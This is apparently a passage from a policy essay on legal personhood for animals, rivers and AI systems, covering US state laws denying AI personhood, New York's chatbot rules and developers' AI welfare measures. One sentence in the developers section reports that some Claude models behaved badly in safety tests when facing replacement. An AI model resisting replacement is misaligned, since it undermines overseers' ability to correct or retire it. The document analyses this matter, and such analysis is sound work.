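*Owners, guardians, and owner-guardians* (Carlisle-Frank and Frank, 2006) reports a survey of a national sample of Americans, grouped by which of those three terms they used for themselves. The groups differed in how they thought about and treated their pets. But people chose their own labels, and someone who already thinks of a dog as family is probably more drawn to "guardian". Carlisle-Frank and Frank say they cannot tell whether the campaign's language changed people or whether the differences already existed.

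A city's law avoids part of this problem because residents do not choose it individually. Helms and Bain (2009) compared 274 dog owners in two northern Californian cities, only one of which legally called owners "guardians". Owners in that city were, if anything, less attached to their dogs. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many had vaccinated their dogs against rabies or obtained a licence.

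This is weak evidence because there was only one city of each kind, so any other difference between them could hide or imitate the effect of the word. Helms and Bain also surveyed people at veterinary and vaccination clinics, which neglectful owners seldom visit, so most respondents' behaviour had little room to improve. Californian law requires dog owners to vaccinate and license their dogs, whatever term it uses for the owners. Still, a large effect on attachment should have been visible, and Helms and Bain found no sign of one.

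### Elephants and chimpanzees in court

The Nonhuman Rights Project, an American campaign group, has tried to win personhood for individual animals through habeas corpus, a procedure for challenging unlawful detention. Its early cases concerned two chimpanzees, Tommy and Kiko. Chesterman notes that courts acknowledged the chimpanzees' intelligence but reasoned that rights go together with duties, which a chimpanzee cannot bear. Critics replied that infants and people in comas have no duties either.

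The group then sought habeas corpus for Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo who had once recognised herself in a mirror. In 2022 New York's highest court ruled against her by five votes to two. The majority accepted that elephants are intelligent but held that habeas corpus protects only human beings. They also feared what a different ruling would mean for farms, pet owners and medical research. In January 2025 the Colorado Supreme Court unanimously rejected a similar claim on behalf of five elephants at a zoo in Colorado Springs. The state's statute gives the right to seek habeas corpus to a "person", so the decision did not depend on how intelligent or social the elephants were.

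These failures cannot show what personhood would have done, but a case from Argentina gives some idea. In 2016 a judge in Mendoza declared a chimpanzee called Cecilia a non-human legal person and ordered her transfer from a zoo to a sanctuary in Brazil. She moved there the following year. The move resulted from the transfer order, which named a sanctuary ready to take her.

An animal can be moved to a sanctuary without becoming a legal person. In 2011 Toronto's city council voted to send its zoo's three elephants to a sanctuary in California, and they arrived in 2013. The council could decide this because the city owned the zoo. Personhood would help most when an owner refuses to move an animal, because it would let someone else bring a claim for the animal.

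### Rivers with and without guardians

New Zealand's Parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017. The law was part of a settlement with the Whanganui iwi, the Māori tribes of the river, who regard it as an ancestor and had been asserting their rights to it since the nineteenth century. Two guardians act for the river, one nominated by the tribes and the other by the government.

Under the settlement, the government also paid NZ$30 million into a fund for the river's health and agreed to contribute NZ$200,000 a year for 20 years to the guardians' costs. Officials who make certain decisions affecting the river must recognise its status and the values set out in the law. The river itself now owns the parts of the riverbed that the government used to own.

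The law left existing private rights in place. A power company, for example, kept its permits to divert water from the headwaters. The guardians have represented the river in planning decisions, but there is little evidence so far that personhood has made the water cleaner.

New Zealand also has something close to the comparison that Kurki imagined for a mountain. In 2010, seven years before the Whanganui settlement, Parliament set up an authority to protect the Waikato River without making the river a legal person. The government and the tribes appoint equal numbers of its members. It has a clean-up fund of about 210 million New Zealand dollars over 30 years, and local plans must follow its strategy. The Waikato shows that a river can have representatives, money and legal force behind it without being a legal person. Comparing the two rivers' water quality would not isolate the effect of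 personhood, however, because the Waikato is larger, flows through more intensively farmed land and has a much bigger fund.

The river's legal personhood put the Whanganui tribes' own understanding of the river into law, which was one of their aims. They might have valued this even if nobody had treated the river differently.

India's version was much weaker. In March 2017 the High Court of Uttarakhand state declared the Ganges and its tributary the Yamuna to be legal persons. It named three officials as their guardians but gave them no new money. The state government appealed, pointing out that the rivers also flow through other states, where its officials have no authority, and asking whether flood victims could sue the river or its guardians. The Supreme Court suspended the ruling that July.

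A national programme to clean up the Ganges, with a budget of about 200 billion rupees, began before the ruling and continued after the ruling was suspended. If the river became cleaner in those years, its brief legal personhood is unlikely to be the reason.

Chesterman describes personhood for rivers as a fiction that protects something valuable through human guardians. This description fits the Whanganui better than the Ganges, whose guardians mainly saw a risk of being sued.

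### Duties, enforcers and money

| Change in law | Duty on people | Who acts on it | Money | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's cruelty law, 1867 | Not to mistreat animals | The ASPCA, later mainly the police | Fines went to the society | Arrests and prosecutions |
| German civil code, 1990 | To pay larger vets' bills; to leave most pets to debtors | Owners, in the civil courts | No new public funds | Courts applied the new rules |
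| California's Proposition 2 | To give hens more room | Prosecutors | No dedicated fund | Fewer hens in cages, fewer eggs |
| "Guardian" laws in US cities | Generally none | Nobody | None | No clear difference |
| UK sentience law, for crabs | None, but an older duty on killing | Campaigners and local authorities | No guaranteed minimum | A promise of guidance on boiling |
| Whanganui River as a person | To recognise the river's status in decisions | Two guardians | A fund and yearly payments | A voice in planning |
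| Waikato River authority | To follow the river strategy | A joint authority | A much larger fund | A long-term clean-up without personhood |
| Ganges as a person | To protect the river | Three officials, until the suspension | Nothing new | The status lapsed within four months |

The clearest changes in conduct came from laws that gave somebody a duty. Some of these duties were effective without a public enforcer. A German dog owner with an unpaid vet's bill has a good reason to sue, so the law only had to let her win. Hens and lobsters cannot sue, and mistreating them costs few people money, so they need prosecutors or campaigners. A budget matters most for ongoing work, such as restoring a river or inspecting farms.

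This comparison also has a selection problem. A legislature usually provides duties, enforcers and money when many people care about the issue, and those people might have changed their behaviour without the law. Cities may have adopted the word "guardian" partly because it cost no money and created no obligations. New York's 2014 change in policing is more informative because the enforcer changed while the offence stayed the same.

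When Britain declared crabs sentient, it already had a rule against causing invertebrates avoidable suffering when killing them. No country has a comparable rule for software, so there would be less existing law to apply if AI systems were declared sentient. Chesterman suggests that legislatures could ban the wanton destruction of social robots, much as they ban cruelty to animals, though he thinks such laws might protect people's feelings more than the robots' welfare.

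Finding someone to enforce protections for chatbots would be harder than it was for horses. Martin's inspectors could watch a carter beat his horse in the street. Most chatbot conversations are private, often visible only to the user and the company that runs the chatbot. The company could act as the inspector, but it would be policing its own customers, and an outside inspector would still need to check how the company itself treats the chatbot.

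## Laws denying AI sentience, and companies' own welfare measures

Some governments have changed the legal status of animals and rivers to protect them. By contrast, several American states have passed laws denying AI a legal status that no American court or legislature had offered. Saudi Arabia announced in 2017 that it had made a robot called Sophia a citizen, but Liebman thinks this was probably a publicity stunt and finds no other case.

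The laws in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee deny AI systems only personhood, a legal status that a legislature can withhold whatever the systems are like. A few newer bills also deny that AI systems are sentient. Whether a system is sentient is a question of fact, so a legislature that denies it may be mistaken.

### Four laws on personhood

Idaho acted first, in 2022, though AI was a side issue. The sponsor, Tammy Nichols, said farming businesses had alerted her to the risk of personhood for animals. Her first draft denied personhood to "animals", which arguably include human beings, so she replaced it with Idaho Legislature's *House Bill 720* (2022). The resulting statute, Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023), bars anyone from granting personhood to AI, nonhuman animals, "environmental elements" or inanimate objects, but doesn't define personhood. Its place in the code, among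 the rules on who can be a party to a civil case, suggests the main aim was to keep such things from suing.

North Dakota's *House Bill No. 1361*, from 2023, only excludes AI from the meaning of "person" in the state's statutes. An earlier draft would also have denied AI "any right personhood entails", but legislators dropped this. The final version governs how courts interpret the word "person" but, as Liebman points out, doesn't forbid anyone to grant AI personhood.

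Utah's law is the broadest of the four. The Utah Legislature (2024) barred every governmental entity from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI. The ban covers courts, agencies, local governments and the legislature itself, although a later legislature could repeal it. The law's list of excluded things also includes weather and astronomical objects. Utah defines legal personhood, which Idaho does not. The definition is "the legal rights and obligations" of an individual or another person, such as a company.

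Tennessee's Senate Bill 837 originally defined "life", "natural person" and "person". According to LegiList's *Senate Bill 837*, the Senate replaced these definitions on 6 April 2026 with a single clarification that "person" does not include AI, software, computer hardware or any type of machine. FastDemocracy's *HB 849* records that the House approved the bill by 93 votes to 2 and that it became Public Chapter 781. AI Law Wiki's *News-Tennessee-AI-Bills-Signed-April-2026* (2026) lists it among six AI measures that Governor Bill Lee signed. Orrick's *Tennessee*, a law firm's tracker, dates the law from 23 April but still describes the original, wider version.

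### Bills in Oklahoma, Kentucky and Ohio

Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed HB 3546, a bill on AI personhood, by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. A Senate committee approved it in April. Five days later it was placed on the Senate's agenda, the last step listed in PRIA's *Oklahoma HB 3546* (2026), and it went no further. HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reports that the sponsor, Cody Maynard, may bring back some of his AI proposals in a new form.

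In September 2026, Kentucky Representative Adrielle Camuel announced a proposal that would confirm that AI is not a person and that nobody can use it to avoid criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced the most ambitious bill, Ohio's *H. B. No. 469*, in September 2025. It would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes" under state law and forbid treating them as conscious or self-aware. An AI system could not marry, own property or serve as a company's officer, director or manager.

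The rest of the bill is about safety and liability:

- Developers, manufacturers and owners would have to give priority to mechanisms that prevent harm.
- Owners would have to supervise any system that could affect people's welfare, property or safety.
- Owners or developers would have to tell the authorities about incidents involving serious injury, death or major property damage.
- Calling a system "aligned" or "ethically trained" would not by itself reduce anyone's liability.
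- The owner or user would be responsible for harm, and the developer could also be liable for a defect.

None of these duties depends on the declaration about sentience. If legislators deleted it, an injured person would still have the same claims, and a developer would still have the same obligations.

The liability rules could produce odd results. "Owner" covers anyone who creates, controls, deploys or operates an AI system, so if a pharmacy's chatbot injured a customer, both the pharmacy and the developer might count as owners. Read literally, the bill would make an owner responsible even if it had been careful. But it also assigns responsibility to the "user who directed or employed the AI", so someone who fell ill after following a chatbot's advice about two medicines might be responsible for her own injury. The official summary, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025), doesn't resolve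 this, but notes that the bill defines "emergent properties", meaning behaviour that nobody programmed, and then never uses the term.

| State | Effect on personhood | Does it deny sentience? | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Bars anyone from granting it to AI | No | Law since 2022 |
| North Dakota | Excludes AI from "person" in state statutes | No | Law since 2023 |
| Utah | Bars public bodies from granting or recognising it | No | Law since 2024 |
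| Tennessee | Excludes AI from "person" in state statutes | No | Law since April 2026 |
| Oklahoma | Would deny it | Not in the sponsor's description | Stalled in the Senate in 2026 |
| Kentucky | Would deny it | Not in the announced proposal | Announced in September 2026 |
| Ohio | Would deny it, along with marriage, property and company office | Yes | Bill in the 2025–2026 session |

### Why legislators want these laws

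Most sponsors say they want to keep humans accountable. According to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*, Maynard has said that AI should have no more rights than a hammer and that companies should not be able to blame it for accidents. If an AI system were a legal person, companies could use it as a shield against liability. But no AI system is a legal person now, so a ban only guards against a future change and gives injured customers no new legal claims.

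The Kentucky proposal resembles California's ban on the defence that an AI caused the harm by itself. Buczek (2026), in *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*, says it targets people who use AI to carry out crimes. Such people generally already have the intent that criminal law requires. Incidents like the Hugging Face break-in are harder because nobody seems to have intended the crime, and denying the AI agents personhood would not change that.

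Sponsors also want to keep AI out of human roles. Maynard mentioned people trying to marry AI companions. Claggett was worried less about weddings than about a spouse's powers, such as making medical or financial decisions for a partner. In Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), the sponsors cited attempts to run chatbots for office, the appointment of AI chief executives and the suicides of people attached to chatbots. The final law might help an election official reject a chatbot's candidacy, but it doesn't protect lonely teenagers, who can become just as attached to a chatbot that isn't legally a person.

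For some legislators the distinction is religious. Mark Pody, who sponsored the Tennessee bill in the Senate, wanted to distinguish AI from "God-created life". Others found the point too obvious to need much argument. An Idaho senator said, "I love my tractor, I love my car, but they don't count."

The Idaho and Utah votes split mostly by party. Liebman counts 162 Republican votes for the two laws and 5 against, and 3 Democratic votes for and 34 against. Those laws also covered animals and nature. Bills about AI alone have drawn much wider support. The margins in Tennessee and Oklahoma required many Democratic votes, and the Kentucky sponsor is a Democrat. But such easy passage is weak evidence of public opinion.

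Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, make a more developed case against AI personhood. They think the architecture of current neural networks makes consciousness unlikely. They argue that even a conscious AI system might lack the single, lasting subject of experience that human rights protect, particularly when it runs as a swarm of copies. They also warn that granting AI almost any right would start a gradual loss of human power.

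The warning is convincing only for some rights. An AI system that could own property could use its wealth to gain influence, and then more rights. Protection from cruelty would do little to help it gain either. Britain has protected animals from cruelty for two centuries without making any of them a legal person.

Hoel and Aguirre are also worried about companies with no humans in charge. They report that Delaware is exploring a business entity, similar to a single-member LLC, that an AI agent would run entirely. Such a company could still do business in a state that denies personhood to AI, with all the powers of a legal person. Ohio's bill tries to prevent this by barring AI systems from managing companies, a ban that the four existing laws lack.

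### A question with no date for review

Tony Rost's essay *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, published in The Regulatory Review, counts at least nine states that have introduced or passed such measures. Rost, who runs The Harder Problem, an organisation concerned with AI consciousness, objects that the laws settle an open scientific question and provide no way to reopen it. None has a sunset clause, which would end the law on a set date unless legislators renewed it, and none calls for scientific review. Washington, South Carolina and Missouri copied Utah's list of excluded things, which includes weather and atmospheric gases as well as AI.

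Rost accepts that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness. He cites a survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 25% to 30% chance that AI would have some form of inner experience within a decade. If they are right, a declaration that all AI is nonsentient will probably still be true in ten years, but legislators who make it would run a considerable risk of being wrong.

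This objection applies to Ohio's bill and to a Missouri bill that would also declare AI "non-sentient". It is weaker against the four laws already in force, because withholding personhood from AI is a policy choice. New evidence about consciousness might be a reason to change that policy, but it could not show that the statute was false. Any of these legislatures could repeal its law at its next session, but none of the laws sets a date for reviewing the question.

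Rost fears that laws denying AI sentience will lead officials and researchers to treat the question as closed. He compares them to the Dickey Amendment of 1996, which forbade the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to spend certain funds on promoting gun control. The amendment did not ban research on gun violence, yet funding for it fell by 96%. The comparison overstates what a law's message can do by itself, because Congress also cut $2.6 million from the agency's injury budget. That was the amount the agency had been spending on firearm research, so managers had good reason to fear losing more. Rost acknowledges that the AI laws don't deal with research funding.

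He suggests a ten-year sunset clause, or an automatic review if a body such as the National Academies finds that the science has changed. Sponsors would probably find the review easier to accept, because the ban would stay in force while legislators reconsidered it. A sunset clause could end a ban just because the legislature forgot to renew it.

The Nonhuman Rights Project (2025), which brought the elephant cases, challenged Utah's law, arguing that the legislature was dictating legal conclusions that judges should reach. A trial court dismissed the suit in May 2025 without ruling on that argument, because it held that it could not properly hear the dispute.

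Another criticism is that legislators have chosen the wrong problem. The law professor Michael Froomkin told SAN that it would be more useful to settle whether a chatbot is a product or a service, because people who sue chatbot companies now have to argue over that question.

### Whether a cruelty law could still pass

Idaho and Utah's treatment of animals suggests that a state that denies AI personhood could later make it a crime to torment an AI system for fun. Both states deny personhood to animals but punish cruelty to them, and neither repealed its cruelty law when it passed the personhood ban.

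Liebman notes that, under the orthodox theory that any holder of legal rights is a person, Utah's cruelty law already makes animals persons to some extent, despite the ban. Utah's definition of personhood as "legal rights and obligations" lends itself to this reading. A defendant charged with tormenting an AI system might argue that the offence gave the system a legal right and so recognised it as a person.

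The argument would probably fail, because it would also undermine Utah's animal cruelty law. Supporters of the ban also assumed that protection could exist without personhood. One representative said the state had other "ways and tools" to protect animals. A senator thought the legislature could give the Great Salt Lake a right to keep functioning without making it a person.

The bans would have more effect on who could enforce such a law. A prosecutor could bring charges, as in animal cases, but a guardian probably could not sue in an AI system's own name, at least in Idaho and Utah. A Utah city that appointed a guardian for AI systems would risk recognising them as persons, which state law forbids.

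The declaration in Ohio's bill would be a more serious obstacle to AI welfare laws than any of the personhood bans. An offence of causing an AI system to suffer could never apply if state law treated every AI system as unable to suffer. Legislators would have to repeal the declaration, create an exception or avoid the subject of suffering, for instance by banning abuse of lifelike robots because it disturbs other people. When Britain recognised crabs as sentient, campaigners could rely on a duty that already existed to prevent avoidable suffering. Ohio's bill would have the opposite effect, excluding AI from future protective laws.

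### What a chatbot may claim to be

New York has regulated what chatbots tell children without declaring what AI is. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law on 27 October 2026, according to *New York just banned AI chatbots from pretending to be human* (Gioino, 2026). It applies to users under 18 and to anyone whose age the company hasn't confirmed. With these users, a chatbot may not pose as a real person or claim to be alive or to have human emotions. It also may not claim a romantic relationship with a child or use flattery designed to keep the child talking. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 for each violation.

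A company can comply with the law without taking any view on sentience. The law protects children from believing something that could harm them, and such a rule could be sensible even if some AI systems did have feelings, because a 14-year-old who thinks a chatbot loves him would still be at risk.

The rule may also influence users' beliefs more than a personhood ban would, because it affects every conversation a teenager has with a chatbot. No study has yet measured the effect. The restrictions on what a chatbot may tell its users are likely to face the free-speech objections that Character Technologies raised in *Garcia*.

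The rule can hinder welfare research, because developers may find it simplest to train a model never to mention having emotions, whoever is asking. The model's denials would then be evidence of its training rather than of what, if anything, it experiences. Claims to have feelings are already poor evidence, because models learn from text written by humans, who do have feelings. A developer could reduce the problem by keeping a version without this training for research.

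### What developers do without a legal duty

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has done the most publicly about AI welfare. It hired a researcher to work on the subject in 2024 and announced a research programme in April 2025. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it tested which tasks the model chose and how it responded to abuse. The model tended to avoid harmful tasks and produced what looked like signs of distress when users kept requesting them. This doesn't show that the model felt anything, because Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful requests, and such training could produce the same behaviour in a system with no feelings.

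In August 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end a conversation in its chat app. The feature is meant for extreme cases, when a user keeps making abusive or harmful demands after the model has tried several times to redirect the conversation. The user can start a new conversation immediately. Anthropic was unsure whether the models could feel anything, but thought the measure was worth taking because it had little downside if they couldn't.

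In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and with them Anthropic could run a retired model again. It also promised to interview models before retiring them and to record any preferences they express, but it did not commit to acting on those preferences. Besides welfare, its reasons were that some Claude models had behaved badly in safety tests when they faced replacement, and that some users miss old models. When Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, it kept the model available to paying customers, and it later set up a newsletter for the model's essays.

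The same month, Anthropic published a constitution that sets out how it wants Claude to think and behave. The document calls Claude's moral status "deeply uncertain". In April 2026, Anthropic researchers reported that a model has internal representations of emotions that affect its behavior. They cautioned, as The Regulatory Review notes, that this does not show whether the model feels anything.

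OpenAI has concentrated on how its models affect users. In June 2025 Joanne Jang, who then led its work on model behaviour, distinguished whether a model is conscious from how conscious it seems to people. She thought science might make progress on the first question, while OpenAI could influence the second through design. It wanted ChatGPT to be warm but without an invented life story, romantic feelings or a fear of death. In its published rules that year, OpenAI told its models not to claim confidently that they were conscious or that they weren't. Ohio's legislature, by contrast, would declare with certainty that AI systems are not sentient.

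Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, opposes the idea of AI welfare. In an August 2025 essay he predicted that developers could build "seemingly conscious AI" within two or three years by combining existing abilities, such as memory, a consistent personality and claims of subjective experience. He expected many people to believe it was conscious and campaign for its rights, which he thought would distract from the needs of humans and animals. He wanted companies to build AI "for people; not to be a person", and to leave out features that suggest an inner life. By November 2025 he was arguing that only biological beings can be conscious, and that researchers should stop work that suggests otherwise.

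Suleyman's design advice doesn't depend on that claim about biology. A company that thinks AI consciousness is possible could also decide not to imitate it, so that users aren't misled. But a system that shows no signs of consciousness might still be conscious, and removing the signs would make this harder to notice. Hoel and Aguirre instead propose changing the architecture, by building "qualiaphobic" networks with minimal capacity for consciousness. If this worked, it would remove the welfare problem. But designers would need to know which architectures can support consciousness, and scientists don't agree on that.

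### Whether the laws have changed what companies do

There is no public sign that the denial laws have changed any of these policies. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah had all passed their laws before Anthropic announced its welfare programme, and the programme has grown since. The laws in force put no duties on developers, so a company can still let its model end abusive conversations in Utah.

The laws may still have influenced companies. Another company may have decided against a welfare programme because politicians were hostile to the idea, without outsiders knowing. A law in a larger state, or one that denied sentience, might also have more effect. Companies may influence legislation too. Maynard said he was responding to confusion about whether AI systems are sentient, and companies that discuss the question in public may add to that confusion.

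Some critics suspect that companies talk about AI consciousness to deflect oversight, and Rost agrees that a company could use claims about moral status to resist regulation. So far, Anthropic's welfare measures have not reduced its exposure to lawsuits. A legislature could keep it that way by specifying that no welfare measure reduces a developer's liability, much as Ohio's bill does for labels such as "aligned".

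### Where product duties and welfare could conflict

A company that sells a dangerous product may have to correct it, recall it or withdraw it from sale. If the product had interests of its own, some of these steps might harm it. The conflict between safety and the product's interests would be more serious for some steps than for others.

Withdrawing a model causes the least trouble. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and reversed it within days. In February 2026, it removed GPT-4o, which several grieving families blame, from ChatGPT entirely. A developer can withdraw such a model from the public and still store its weights. Stored weights don't endanger users unless someone steals them, and keeping them may help injured people, because a company facing a lawsuit has to preserve relevant evidence. Nobody knows whether being stored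 and never run is good for a model.

Correcting a model usually means retraining it, which can change its apparent preferences. Salib and Goldstein count retraining as an attack on an AI system's goals. But if a chatbot encourages delusions, its developer can't reasonably leave it that way for the chatbot's sake. Keeping a copy of the old weights would preserve the earlier version without exposing anyone to it. In its constitution, Anthropic also puts correction first by asking Claude not to undermine human efforts to correct, retrain or shut it down.

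A duty to destroy a model conflicts with a promise to preserve it. Under New York's new law, Gioino reports, the state can order companies to destroy unlawfully collected data and any AI models trained on it. The Federal Trade Commission has issued similar orders, including one in 2021 that made the photo app Everalbum delete facial recognition models built from users' pictures. Such orders stop a company from profiting from data it had no right to use, and a company that kept the weights might be tempted to use them later. Anthropic's constitution promises to preserve model weights except in extreme cases, such as a legal requirement, so a destruction order would override the promise. A court that took welfare seriously could instead order the company to hand the weights to an independent custodian, which would also stop the company from profiting from them.

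A model's ability to end conversations could protect it but also harm users. Someone in despair may be abusive, and a chatbot that cut him off might leave him with nobody to talk to. His family could then argue that the feature was a design defect. Anthropic tells its models not to use the feature when a user may be about to harm himself or someone else, but this exception relies on the model to recognise the danger.

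Safety testing may be the hardest conflict to avoid. Suppose a chatbot encourages violence in one out of every 100,000 abusive conversations. If its developer runs n abusive test conversations, the chance of seeing the fault at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ

This reaches 95% only when n is about 300,000. Product liability gives a developer a reason to run all of these tests, because a fault it finds and corrects can't injure a customer. If the model could suffer, the same tests would be 300,000 episodes of abuse. Letting the model end tests early would spare it some of that abuse, but could also hide faults that appear only late in a conversation.

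British law requires scientists to get a licence for painful procedures on octopuses, which means showing that the likely benefit justifies the harm. AI developers need no such permission. If HB 469 passed, Ohio could still limit abusive testing of AI models, but it would have to justify the limits on grounds other than the model's suffering.
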